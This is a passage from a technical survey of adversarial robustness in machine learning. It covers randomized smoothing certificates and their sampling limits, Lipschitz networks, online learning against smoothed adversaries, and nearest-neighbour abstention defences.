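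An attacker can raise the abstention rate. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the correct label with barely more than half the votes. The exact g would still answer correctly, but the sampled version would often abstain. If a spam filter lets through whatever it cannot classify, a forced abstention may be as harmful as an error.

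### Deriving the radius

The proof bounds the damage a perturbation δ could do with the worst possible f. The noisy copies of x form a bell-shaped cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. The defender knows only that f gives the candidate label to at least a share p of the cloud around x.

The proof minimizes the candidate label's share of the vote after the shift over all functions f that give wrong answers on at most 1 − p of the original cloud. Wrong answers reduce that share most at points that are much more common in the shifted cloud than in the original one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily with that distance. The worst f therefore gives the candidate label to everything up to some distance t in that direction and the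 wrong label to everything beyond.

In any one direction, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The share of the original cloud within distance t is Φ(t/σ), so t has to equal σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the cloud by the length of δ, written |δ|, brings its centre that much closer to the boundary. The candidate's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

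With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 leaves the candidate with at least Φ(0.326) of the votes, about 63%, and at length 1.16 this minimum falls to 50%. Because p is a lower bound on the candidate's share, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must vote for the candidate before the procedure can use p = 0.99.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. A perturbation as long as that radius, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by 0.021.

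*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same radius. If P(x) is the candidate's true share at x, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. It is at least Φ⁻¹(p) at the original input and must fall to 0 before the candidate loses its majority, so the input has to move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

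No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because the worst-case f in the proof is consistent with p. But that f switches abruptly from one label to the other along a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, which real networks usually don't do. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to certificates ignoring what else is known about the network. It estimates larger radii by also using a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, though its adjusted accuracies are approximations and not guarantees.

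### How sampling limits the radius

Suppose f gives the same label to all N noisy copies in a sample. The true share of noisy copies that get this label may be 100%, in which case g is robust at any distance, but a finite sample cannot establish that. If the true share were P, all N copies would get the label with probability P^N. This probability is less than 0.1% when P is below 0.001^(1/N), so 0.001^(1/N) is the best lower bound on the share available at 99.9% confidence.

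For N = 100,000 this gives p = 0.999931, so we cannot rule out from the sample that f fails on about 7 noisy copies in 100,000. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.81, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ however good the network is. At σ = 0.5, that limit is 1.9.

More sampling raises this cap very slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies that all receive the same label, and 5σ takes about 24 million. With 10,000 copies, which later experiments often use to save time, the cap is 3.20σ.

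### What the noise costs in accuracy

A larger σ raises the cap on the radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured both effects with denoised smoothing. This method cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the procedure labelled correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius, using 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

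| Test | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, not from successful attacks. The cap is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5.

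ImageNet pictures keep more of their content at the same σ because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, a given noise level can remove less content from a picture with more pixels. For example, shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages every 16 pixels into one and cuts noise of 0.5 per pixel to 0.125.

Noise also restricts which classifiers the defender can use. Suppose the input is a single number, and the correct label is B on a band 0.6 wide and A on both sides of it. If the base classifier labels every input correctly, smoothing it with σ = 0.5 still produces a classifier that never predicts B. Even at the centre of the band, only 45% of the noisy copies stay inside, so the majority vote is A everywhere.

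The defender can fix this by widening the band in the base classifier to 0.8, which makes the smoothed band almost exactly 0.6 wide. The labels are then correct, but B gets only 58% of the votes at the centre, so the certified radius there is about 0.10, although the nearest boundary is 0.30 away. Smoothing does not move straight boundaries, and Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear base classifier the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. The problem arises for classes enclosed by other classes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that the decision boundaries of smoothed classifiers shrink, which makes accuracy uneven across classes.

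High dimension makes the restriction more severe. If a base classifier recognises a class only within a ball around one typical CIFAR-10 picture, then at σ = 0.5 the ball needs a radius of about 28 for that class to receive any votes at the centre. A base classifier therefore has to learn what very noisy pictures look like.

Ordinary networks are not trained on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, found that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training, but warned that the training can reduce clean accuracy. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved for two-class problems that the usual trade-offs do not hold for all data distributions, and that training on noise cannot be expected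 to help without stronger assumptions about the distribution.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Better base classifiers have improved the results considerably. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and the smoothed network had a clean accuracy of 57%. At the same radius and noise level, the denoising system that Sun and colleagues tested certifies 52.4%, with an accuracy of 74.4% at radius 0. Salman and colleagues had already raised certified accuracy by training on perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier. On the much easier MNIST digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at radius 1.25, up from 89.8%.

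Sun and colleagues also let σ vary from input to input, which softens the conflict between small and large radii.

The main alternative to random noise for ℓ2 certificates is the Lipschitz network, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Its layers ensure that no score changes by more than the distance the input moves. If the top score leads the next by 0.8, a perturbation shorter than 0.4 cannot close the gap, because it changes each score by less than 0.4. This certificate needs one run of the network and no random sampling.

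A Lipschitz network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reaches 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It certifies 70.6% of pictures at radius 0.14, 57.2% at 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. Denoised smoothing at σ = 0.25 certifies about 57% at radius 0.5 and has higher clean accuracy, but it needs two large pretrained networks and 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, which take about 14 seconds to process on a fast graphics card.

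Lipschitz networks are also getting larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to one to two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

Lin and colleagues try to eliminate the computation that sampling requires by replacing the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the input. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, their confidence bound comes from samples of this approximation, so it may not hold for the actual network if the approximation is wrong. This makes their higher certified accuracies hard to compare with those of ordinary smoothing.

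All these are ℓ2 radii, which convert poorly to the ℓ∞ radii used in most public benchmarks. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. At 1.75, smoothing with the best of the three noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested certifies only 7.3% of pictures, against 32.24% for the small 2020 network trained directly for ℓ∞ certification. The gap is smaller at 2/255, where smoothing certifies at least 57% and the network that Melis and colleagues verified reaches 65.08%.

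### Certificates at small noise levels

Small noise would preserve accuracy, but certifying a useful radius by vote would then take an enormous number of noisy copies. At σ = 0.1, a radius of 0.5 is 5σ, and certifying it takes 24 million copies that all receive the same label. At σ = 0.05, the same radius is 10σ and takes about 10^24.

Crespo and Teramae (2024), in *Smoothed Robustness Analysis*, address this with a framework modelled on smoothed analysis that includes worst-case analysis, average-case analysis and randomised smoothing as special cases. A simple expression shows how one measure can do this:

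max over |δ| ≤ ε of [ E over z of ℓ(h(x + δ + σz), y) ].

Setting σ to 0 gives the worst-case loss of model h, and setting ε to 0 gives its average loss under noise. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a value below 1/2 means the correct label wins the majority vote for every δ, as in randomised smoothing.

Their own certificate replaces the vote with the classification margin, the difference between the correct label's score and the highest wrong score. A vote records only which label won on each noisy copy, while the margin also records by how much. This makes a large difference for networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, so does its average over the noise. An average margin of M therefore stays positive for every perturbation shorter than M/L, whatever the value of σ.

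With M = 0.8 and L = 2, the radius is 0.4. At σ = 0.01, a vote over 100,000 noisy copies could certify a radius of at most 0.038. Estimating the average margin also takes few copies when the noise is small, because the margin's standard deviation across copies is at most Lσ, which is 0.02 here.

Crespo and Teramae tested fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They found that their approach improved robustness to adversarial perturbations and noise. In *Trustworthy machine learning*, a thesis that includes this work, Crespo adds that the compared networks had Lipschitz constraints and that training maximised the ordinary margin, the average margin under noise, or the radius from randomised smoothing.

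The radius M/L is only useful when L is known and small, so this kind of certificate, unlike the vote, does not extend to arbitrary networks. When σ is very small, the average margin is almost the same as the ordinary margin, and the certificate is close to what a Lipschitz network provides without noise. Most of the worst-case protection then comes from the Lipschitz limit on the scores, which reduces accuracy.

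The formulas that Crespo used in training also require orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of the vectors passing through them. Crespo considered these too slow for the larger networks that harder datasets need, and proposed a more practical way to maximise the average margin. Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter networks use orthogonal layers, so speed is a weaker objection in 2026 than when Crespo raised it.

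## Learning against a smoothed adversary

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier that has finished training. Smoothed analysis also covers classifiers that keep learning while an adversary chooses their inputs, such as a spam filter facing spammers who rewrite their messages after every rejection. An adversary that chooses inputs with perfect precision can make such a learner fail indefinitely on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, but a little randomness in the adversary's choices makes the task learnable again.

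### Online classification and regret

Online classification runs for T rounds. In round t, the adversary picks an input xₜ, the learner predicts its label, and the learner then sees the correct label yₜ. The adversary may also choose the correct labels, so nobody can promise a small number of mistakes. If the labels are coin flips, every learner is wrong about half the time. The usual measure is therefore regret, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best classifier in some class H, picked in hindsight:

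regret = (mistakes of the learner) − min over h in H of (mistakes of h on the same inputs).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's error rate ends up no worse than that of the best classifier in H.

When the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the best achievable regret is about √(dT), where d is the VC dimension of H. A threshold classifier on the unit interval labels an input positive if it is at or above some threshold θ, and negative otherwise. The class of threshold classifiers has d = 1, the smallest useful VC dimension, because a single input can receive either label, depending on θ, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs positive and the larger one negative.

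### How an adversary bisects

An adversary who may choose exact inputs can defeat every learner on this class. The first input is 0.5. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the other label correct. If the correct label is "positive", the threshold must be at or below 0.5, and the next input is 0.25. If it is "negative", the next input is 0.75. Each round halves the interval that could contain the threshold. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while some threshold in the remaining interval fits every label, so the regret is T. Guessing at random helps little, because the adversary can make the less likely guess the correct one, so the learner still errs in at least half the rounds on average.

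The Littlestone dimension of a class H is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some classifier in H still fits all the labels. For thresholds between n points it is about log₂ n, and for thresholds on the whole unit interval it is infinite. The best possible regret against a worst-case adversary over T rounds is about √T times the square root of this dimension, so thresholds on the unit interval are impossible to learn against such an adversary even though their VC dimension is 1.

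Bisection needs extreme precision, though. After about 50 rounds the adversary must place inputs roughly as finely as standard computer arithmetic allows. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, called infinite precision an unreasonable power to grant a real-world opponent. In their model, the adversary still picks each input after seeing everything that has happened, but uniform noise between −γ/2 and γ/2 then shifts it. They proved that the regret on thresholds is at most

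2 + √(2T(4 log T + log(1/γ))).

With a million rounds and γ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is about 12,500, or 1.25% of the rounds. Halving the noise adds only log 2 inside the inner bracket, so even noise far too small to notice makes thresholds learnable.

### The smoothed adversary

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses a more general definition. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution, and the input is drawn from it. The density of this distribution may be at most 1/s times that of a base distribution, here uniform, where the smoothness s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the adversary has to use the base distribution itself, and as s approaches 0 it can choose almost any distribution. Uniform noise of width γ on the unit interval corresponds to s = γ.

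Equivalently, a set of inputs with probability q under the base distribution has probability at most q/s under the adversary's. This limit stops the bisection. With s = 0.01 and a uniform base distribution, the adversary must spread each input over a total length of at least 0.01. The adversary can bisect for about six rounds, until the interval that could contain the threshold is roughly that short. After that, more and more of the draws fall outside the interval.

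Suppose some threshold fits all the labels, and the learner always predicts as if it were in the middle of the remaining interval. Every mistake then at least halves the interval. After 17 mistakes its length is below 0.000008, so each later draw lands in it with probability below 0.0008. Over 1,000 rounds, that adds less than one expected mistake. The learner makes fewer than 18 mistakes on average, whereas a precise adversary could force 1,000.

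For general classes and arbitrary labels, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved that some learner has an expected regret of about

√(Td·log(T/(ds))),

plus a smaller term of order d·log(T/(ds)). The VC dimension has replaced the Littlestone dimension, and the adversary's precision enters only through a logarithm. For thresholds over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the main term is about 4,300 at s = 0.01 and 4,800 at s = 0.0001. An adversary a hundred times as precise therefore costs the learner only 12% more.

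The bound holds for adaptive adversaries, who choose each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the learner's responses. Haghtalab proved a similar bound in 2018 for oblivious adversaries, who commit to all their distributions in advance. For adaptive adversaries, the best earlier bounds could be infinite even for classes with a small VC dimension.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty show that no learner can do much better. They cut the unit interval into 1/s pieces of length s and consider classifiers that give every input in a piece the same label. The adversary may use the uniform distribution on a single piece, because it has smoothness s. The randomness within the piece doesn't affect the label, so the adversary is effectively choosing exactly among 1/s points. With s = 0.01 there are 100 such points, and the adversary can force about six mistakes using thresholds between them.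 Combining d problems of this kind gives a lower bound of order √(Td·log(1/(ds))).

### Hiding each input among random draws

The difficult part of the upper bound is that an adaptive adversary's inputs depend on one another and on the learner. The proof gets around this with a coupling, a thought experiment that generates the adversary's inputs and a pool of independent base draws together. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, found a short way to build it. In each round:

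1. Draw k inputs from the base distribution.
2. Keep each draw z with probability s times the ratio of the adversary's density to the base density at z. Smoothness ensures that this is never more than 1.
3. If any draws remain, pick one of them at random as the round's input. If none remain, take a fresh draw from the adversary's distribution.

For example, if the adversary has chosen the uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.01, step 2 keeps exactly the draws that fall in the interval. In general, it keeps more draws where the adversary's density is high, in the proportion needed for the final input to follow the adversary's distribution.

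Each draw survives step 2 with probability s on average, so all k draws in a round fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that this happens in any of T rounds is at most T(1 − s)ᵏ, which is small once k is a little more than (log T)/s. For s = 0.01 and T = 1,000, taking k = 2(log T)/s gives 1,382 draws per round and a total failure chance of about 0.0009. Unless a round fails, all 1,000 of the adversary's inputs belong to a pool of 1.38 million independent draws from the base distribution. The adversary's strategy affects which members of the pool become inputs, but not the pool itself.

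A pool of independent draws is useful because standard VC theory applies to it. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty's learner first replaces H with a finite list of classifiers, so that each member of H has a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of base draws. It then runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that predicts by weighted vote and lowers the weight of classifiers that make mistakes. Hedge has low regret against the best classifier on the list, but an adaptive adversary might steer inputs into the small region where the best member of H and its stand-in disagree.

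The coupling limits how often they can do so, because the inputs in that region cannot outnumber the pool draws there. For thresholds, the list can be a grid with spacing 0.00001. Each cell between neighbouring grid points contains on average about 14 of the 1.38 million pool draws. With probability above 99.9%, all 100,000 cells contain fewer than 40 draws. Steering therefore causes fewer than 40 extra mistakes in 1,000 rounds. The standard bound for Hedge with 100,000 classifiers adds at most 76, so the expected regret is below 120.

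The same method helps in other online problems, but smoothness alone does not make all of them easy. In one balancing task, an algorithm gives each arriving vector a plus or minus sign to keep the running total small. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty show that an adaptive adversary can force the total to grow as fast as in the worst case even with s = 1/(20n²T²), where n is the number of coordinates. An algorithm can keep the total far smaller if the vectors also vary equally in every direction.

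### Efficient algorithms

A list of 100,000 thresholds is manageable, but the list can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The general bound on its size is (41/ε)ᵈ, or about 10⁶⁶ when ε = 0.00001 and d = 10. Practical learners instead search for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the data so far. Theorists count each search as a single step and call an algorithm efficient if it needs only a moderate number of searches and other operations. Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that counting each search as one step does not make online learning tractable against worst-case adversaries.

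Always using the classifier with the fewest past errors, called the leader, fails even when every input is the same. Suppose the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative". If the adversary chooses the label that makes the current leader wrong in every round, the learner is always wrong, while the better of the two classifiers is wrong about half the time. Follow the perturbed leader fixes this by adding random noise to the past data before each search for the leader, so that the adversary cannot predict which classifier the search will return.

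Block and colleagues create this noise with made-up examples drawn from the base distribution. Their algorithm runs one search per round and has a regret of about √(dT·(log T)/s). *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) improved this to about √(dT/√s) for two-label problems, also with one search per round. Its algorithm draws a random number of made-up examples to stand in for future inputs. This works because, by the coupling, the adversary's future inputs also look like a selection from base draws.

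Both bounds grow with a power of 1/s instead of its logarithm, and some of this faster growth is unavoidable. Block and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this type needs a total running time of at least order 1/√s, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee a regret below T/200 on all finite classes of up to 1/s classifiers. A learner can therefore beat a very precise smoothed adversary in principle, but perhaps no learner can do so in a reasonable time.

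### When nobody knows the base distribution

All these learners need to know the base distribution or at least be able to sample from it. In practice, a spam filter is not given the distribution that limits its opponents. Block and colleagues showed that if the learner does not know the base distribution, an adversary can force a regret of at least T/2 in learning thresholds whenever T is at most 1/s.

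A simple version of this adversary flips T coins in advance to decide the labels and bisects accordingly, which fixes the inputs x₁ to x_T. If the base distribution is uniform over those T points, choosing xₜ with certainty gives it T times its base probability, which smoothness permits when T is at most 1/s. The bisecting adversary is then a smoothed adversary. The learner could stop this adversary by considering only the T points, but does not know which points they are.

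Learning is possible again over longer periods. In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, Blanchard (2024) gave an algorithm, R-Cover, whose regret is of order √(dT/s), up to logarithmic factors. There is a limit to how often a smoothed adversary can reach parts of the input space that earlier inputs did not explore, and R-Cover relies on this limit. Blanchard also proved a lower bound of the same order, which holds even if some classifier in the class is always right. The regret of learners that do not know the base distribution must therefore include a factor of √(1/s), whereas learners that know it can reduce this factor to √log(1/s).

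R-Cover is not efficient. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary labels and an unknown base distribution. The algorithm follows the perturbed leader, but before each search it adds the noise to the inputs it has already seen, giving each one a fresh normally distributed bonus or penalty for being labelled positive. It does not need samples from the base distribution, and it does not need to know s or T in advance. Its regret is about d√(T/s), which is √d times the optimum.

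The table compares these bounds for classification. The last column uses d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and s = 0.01 and omits constants and all logarithmic factors except log(1/s), so its values are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

| Base distribution | Efficient? | Regret | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | No | √(dT·log(1/s)) | 6,800 | Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty |
| Known | Yes | √(dT/√s) | 10,000 | Haghtalab, Han and colleagues |
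| Known | Yes | √(dT/s) | 31,600 | Block and colleagues |
| Unknown | No | √(dT/s) | 31,600 | Blanchard |
| Unknown | Yes | d√(T/s) | 100,000 | Voitovych and colleagues |

Regression, where the learner predicts a number and its loss is the squared error, was harder to settle. Blanchard's regression bound compares the learner with a function fixed before the game starts. Blanchard left open whether a learner could also achieve low regret under the stronger comparison, against the function that is best on the actual data. In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Chen and Yu (2026) proved that it can, even if the adversary chooses the responses freely within a bounded range and the base distribution is unknown. The regret is again about √(dT/s), where d is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical outputs.

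Chen and Yu also proved a lower bound for linear predictors with at least two inputs. It matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when T is large enough. Their algorithm, Hedge-Cover, serves only to prove that such a learner exists. It tracks (2T + 1)ᵀ hypotheses, or about 17 trillion for ten rounds.

### A weaker rival instead of a weaker adversary

Regret can also become manageable if the adversary can still choose inputs precisely but the learner is compared with a weaker competitor. In *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) apply this weaker comparison to ordinary learning from random examples, where it reduces the computation required. They study labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. Nearly all earlier efficient algorithms for such problems relied on strong assumptions about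 the inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution. With the weaker comparison, it is enough that the inputs are bounded or rarely take extreme values.

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, applied the idea to online learning. In their first version, the rival has to be robust. It counts as wrong in a round if any point within distance γ of the input would receive the wrong label from it. The learner only has to label the actual input correctly. Its regret against the best robust rival is at most

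√(Td·log(eC/d)),

where e is about 2.718 and C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space. On the unit interval with γ = 0.01, C is 50, and the bound for thresholds is about 70 in 1,000 rounds.

The learner can still do badly against the bisecting adversary. From the seventh input on, all the inputs lie within 0.016 of one another, so a threshold that correctly labels both a positive and a negative input must be within 0.01 of at least one of them. Over these rounds, the best robust rival can do no better than always give the more common label. If the adversary picks the correct labels by coin flips, both the rival and the learner are wrong about half the time. The guarantee is useful when some classifier in H keeps its boundary away from most inputs. Yang and colleagues' well-separated classes allow this if H contains a suitable classifier. In Tsipras and colleagues'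 toy task, the classes overlap, so every robust rival errs fairly often.

A second version tests the rival on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, much as randomised smoothing does. The rival counts as right only if it labels more than a share 1/2 + τ/2 of the copies correctly, where τ is a small lead. For inputs in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the regret is of order √(Tdn·log(1/(τσ))). A third version requires the rival's numerical score to exceed a margin, and works only for classes whose scores change at a limited rate.

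All three versions of the bound depend on the logarithm of the required distance, noise or margin. The classical guarantee for the perceptron, an early linear classifier, instead allows up to 1/γ² mistakes when a linear classifier separates the labels with margin γ, or 10,000 at γ = 0.01. The weakness of the new bounds is that they depend on the size of the input space. For γ = 0.01 and a ball in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture), the guaranteed upper limit on log C is about 16,000, so the resulting bound is below T only after more than 16,000 × d rounds. Montasser and colleagues proved that this dependence on the input space is unavoidable for some classes.

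### What smoothness assumes about an attacker

The smoothed adversary is a good model of an opponent who can influence the input but cannot choose it exactly. If a classifier fails on one in a million base draws, an adversary with s = 0.01 can cause a failure in at most one in 10,000 attempts on average. This limit does not apply to attackers who can choose inputs exactly, such as one who uploads an image file or inserts specific inputs into an otherwise random stream.

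When inputs are high-dimensional, the smoothness assumption constrains the adversary much less than it seems to. Suppose a small picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the camera adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each. Relative to a uniform base distribution, the smoothness s is then at most about 10^(−1,846). Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, point out that this problem is general to Gaussian noise around an unknown centre, since 1/s grows exponentially with the dimension for any fixed base distribution.

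The logarithmic regret bound still holds at such a tiny s, but log(1/s) is at least 4,250. An attacker who controls every pixel exactly must still choose one of 256^3,072 possible digital pictures, and so is a smoothed adversary with s = 256^(−3,072) and log(1/s) of about 17,000. The noise therefore reduces the number of rounds the learner needs by a factor of about four at best. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the bound is uninformative until after several billion rounds, with or without the noise. The bounds for efficient algorithms and unknown base distributions are useless at these values because they grow with a power of 1/s.

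Smoothness also fails if the attacker uses inputs that have zero probability under the base distribution. If the base distribution covers only ordinary photographs, for example, no positive s describes an attacker who submits computer-generated patterns. A learner can choose a broader base distribution that includes such inputs, but this usually means a smaller s for everything else.

Even when the assumption holds, low regret only limits how many more mistakes the learner makes over many rounds than the best available classifier. Unlike a certificate, it guarantees nothing about any particular input. The learner must also see the correct label after every prediction. A spam filter may get this feedback when users report messages, but many deployed classifiers rarely do.

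In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych and colleagues instead assume that the learner has a simulator that generates sequences similar to the real inputs. The inputs may depend on one another arbitrarily, and their distribution may be arbitrarily concentrated. A function fixed before nature draws the inputs determines the correct labels. If this function belongs to a class of VC dimension d and the simulator is exact, the regret can be as low as about d·log T. If the function lies outside the class, no learner can succeed in general using only complete simulated sequences, even when d is 1.

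A simulator that can continue any given sequence removes this obstacle. An efficient algorithm then has a regret of about √(dT(1 + K)), where K measures how far the simulator's distribution is from the true one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This helps with high-dimensional physical systems whose state evolves with Gaussian noise, for which smoothness-based bounds grow exponentially with the dimension. But the whole sequence of inputs is drawn before the first round, so the model excludes attackers who change their inputs in response to the learner's predictions.

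## Abstention against an adversary limited to random directions

A smoothed adversary cannot place an input exactly where it wants. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, studied a different restriction, in which the adversary can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in random directions. This adversary defeats every classifier that must always answer, but a simple classifier that is allowed to abstain can withstand it.

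### Long moves in random directions

The earlier layers of an image network convert the pixels of a picture x into n₂ numbers, the features F(x), and the last layer computes the label scores from them. Unlike Lipschitz networks, ordinary networks have no useful limit on their sensitivity to small changes, so an invisible change to the pixels may change the features a lot.

The model of Balcan and colleagues takes this property to its extreme. For each input, the adversary gets a random subspace with n₃ dimensions and may move F(x) any distance within it. It can choose any point on a random line through F(x) if n₃ is 1, or on a random plane through F(x) if n₃ is 2. It knows the network, the classifier, the true label and the subspace before it chooses. The true label stays the same because the move represents a tiny change to the pixels.

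The journal version, *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023), adds a second motivation, strategic classification, in which people alter their own observable features to get the label they want. It also constructs a mapping that fits the model exactly. Natural inputs have only whole-number coordinates, and the attacker may move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1/4. The mapping leaves natural inputs where they are but stretches any deviation from them along a long vector w, whose direction is random and differs from one natural input to the next. If w has length 1,000, a deviation of 0.25 along w moves the features by 250,000.

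Real networks are less extreme than this model because their features have a limited range and the directions an attacker can reach do not form an exact subspace. Balcan and colleagues offer the model as an abstraction, not a design for new networks. Their method is meant for a network that has already been trained, perhaps adversarially, but that attackers still fool too often, and it changes only the network's last step.

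### Why a classifier that always answers fails

A classifier that cannot abstain has at least one class that this adversary can attack successfully about half the time, however well the network separates the classes. For at least 99% of that class's inputs, at least 49% of random directions lead to a wrong label at some distance. The same proof works with any margin smaller than 1%.

The proof starts with a ball in feature space, centred on the origin, that contains at least 99% of the inputs of every class, and a much larger ball around it. Because there are two or more labels, at least one class, say "cat", occupies at most half the volume of the large ball. A random point in that ball therefore has a label other than "cat" with probability at least 1/2.

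If we shift the large ball so that its centre is the feature vector of a cat picture, the old and new balls share 99% of their volume, because the shift is tiny compared with the radius. A random point in the shifted ball has a label other than "cat" with probability at least 49%. The direction from the picture to this point is uniformly random, so at least 49% of directions contain a point with a wrong label. The adversary knows the direction and only has to choose the distance to reach such a point.

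Reshaping the boundary does not help, because protecting one class exposes another. Linear classifiers do even worse than the theorem requires, because the adversary can move both ways along its line. Far out in one direction, the classifier chooses the label whose score rises fastest, and far out the other way, it chooses the label whose score falls fastest in the first direction. These labels differ, so at least one is wrong, and the adversary almost always wins.

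This result depends on the directions being random. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* contrasts this adversary with one who can change only one feature, but by any amount. Suppose all positive examples have the features (1, 1, 1) and all negative ones (−1, −1, −1). A majority vote over the three signs is then always right, because the adversary can flip only one of them.

The proof involves very large distances. In the 2020 version, the large ball's radius is √n₂/0.01 times the small ball's, or about 2,260 times in 512 dimensions. Crossing a flat boundary requires much less movement. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically advances towards the boundary by about 1/√512 of the distance travelled, so the adversary needs to move about 23 times the distance to the boundary. Whether small pixel changes can move a real network's features that far depends on the network.

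### Nearest neighbour with a distance limit

Most of an unbounded feature space is far from any training example, and a classifier that must answer has to label all of it. The defence that Balcan and colleagues propose answers only near the training data. It has two settings, a distance threshold τ and a separation distance b, and works as follows:

1. Delete every training point that lies closer than b to a training point of another class.
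2. Compute the features of the new input and find the nearest remaining training point.
3. If that point is closer than τ, return its label. Otherwise answer "don't know".

A robust error now means that the adversary can obtain a wrong label, and abstentions do not count. Without the deletion step, the adversary succeeds only if its subspace passes within τ of a training point of another class. If such a point is at distance 2τ from the input, a third of all lines through the input pass close enough in two dimensions, but in 512 dimensions the fraction is below 10⁻¹⁵³.

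For a given input, Balcan and colleagues bound the probability of a robust error by

m·(cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂−n₃).

- m is the number of training points.
- τ is the distance threshold.
- r is the distance from the input's features to the nearest training point of another class.
- n₂ is the number of dimensions of the feature space.
- n₃ is the number of dimensions in which the adversary can move.
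- c is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The theorem assumes that τ is small compared with r√(1 − n₃/n₂). The proof builds the adversary's subspace one random direction at a time and, after each step, tracks only the part of the distance to a training point that the chosen directions cannot cover. This part shrinks to about r√(1 − n₃/n₂), which explains the square root. The factor m comes from adding up the risk over all training points.

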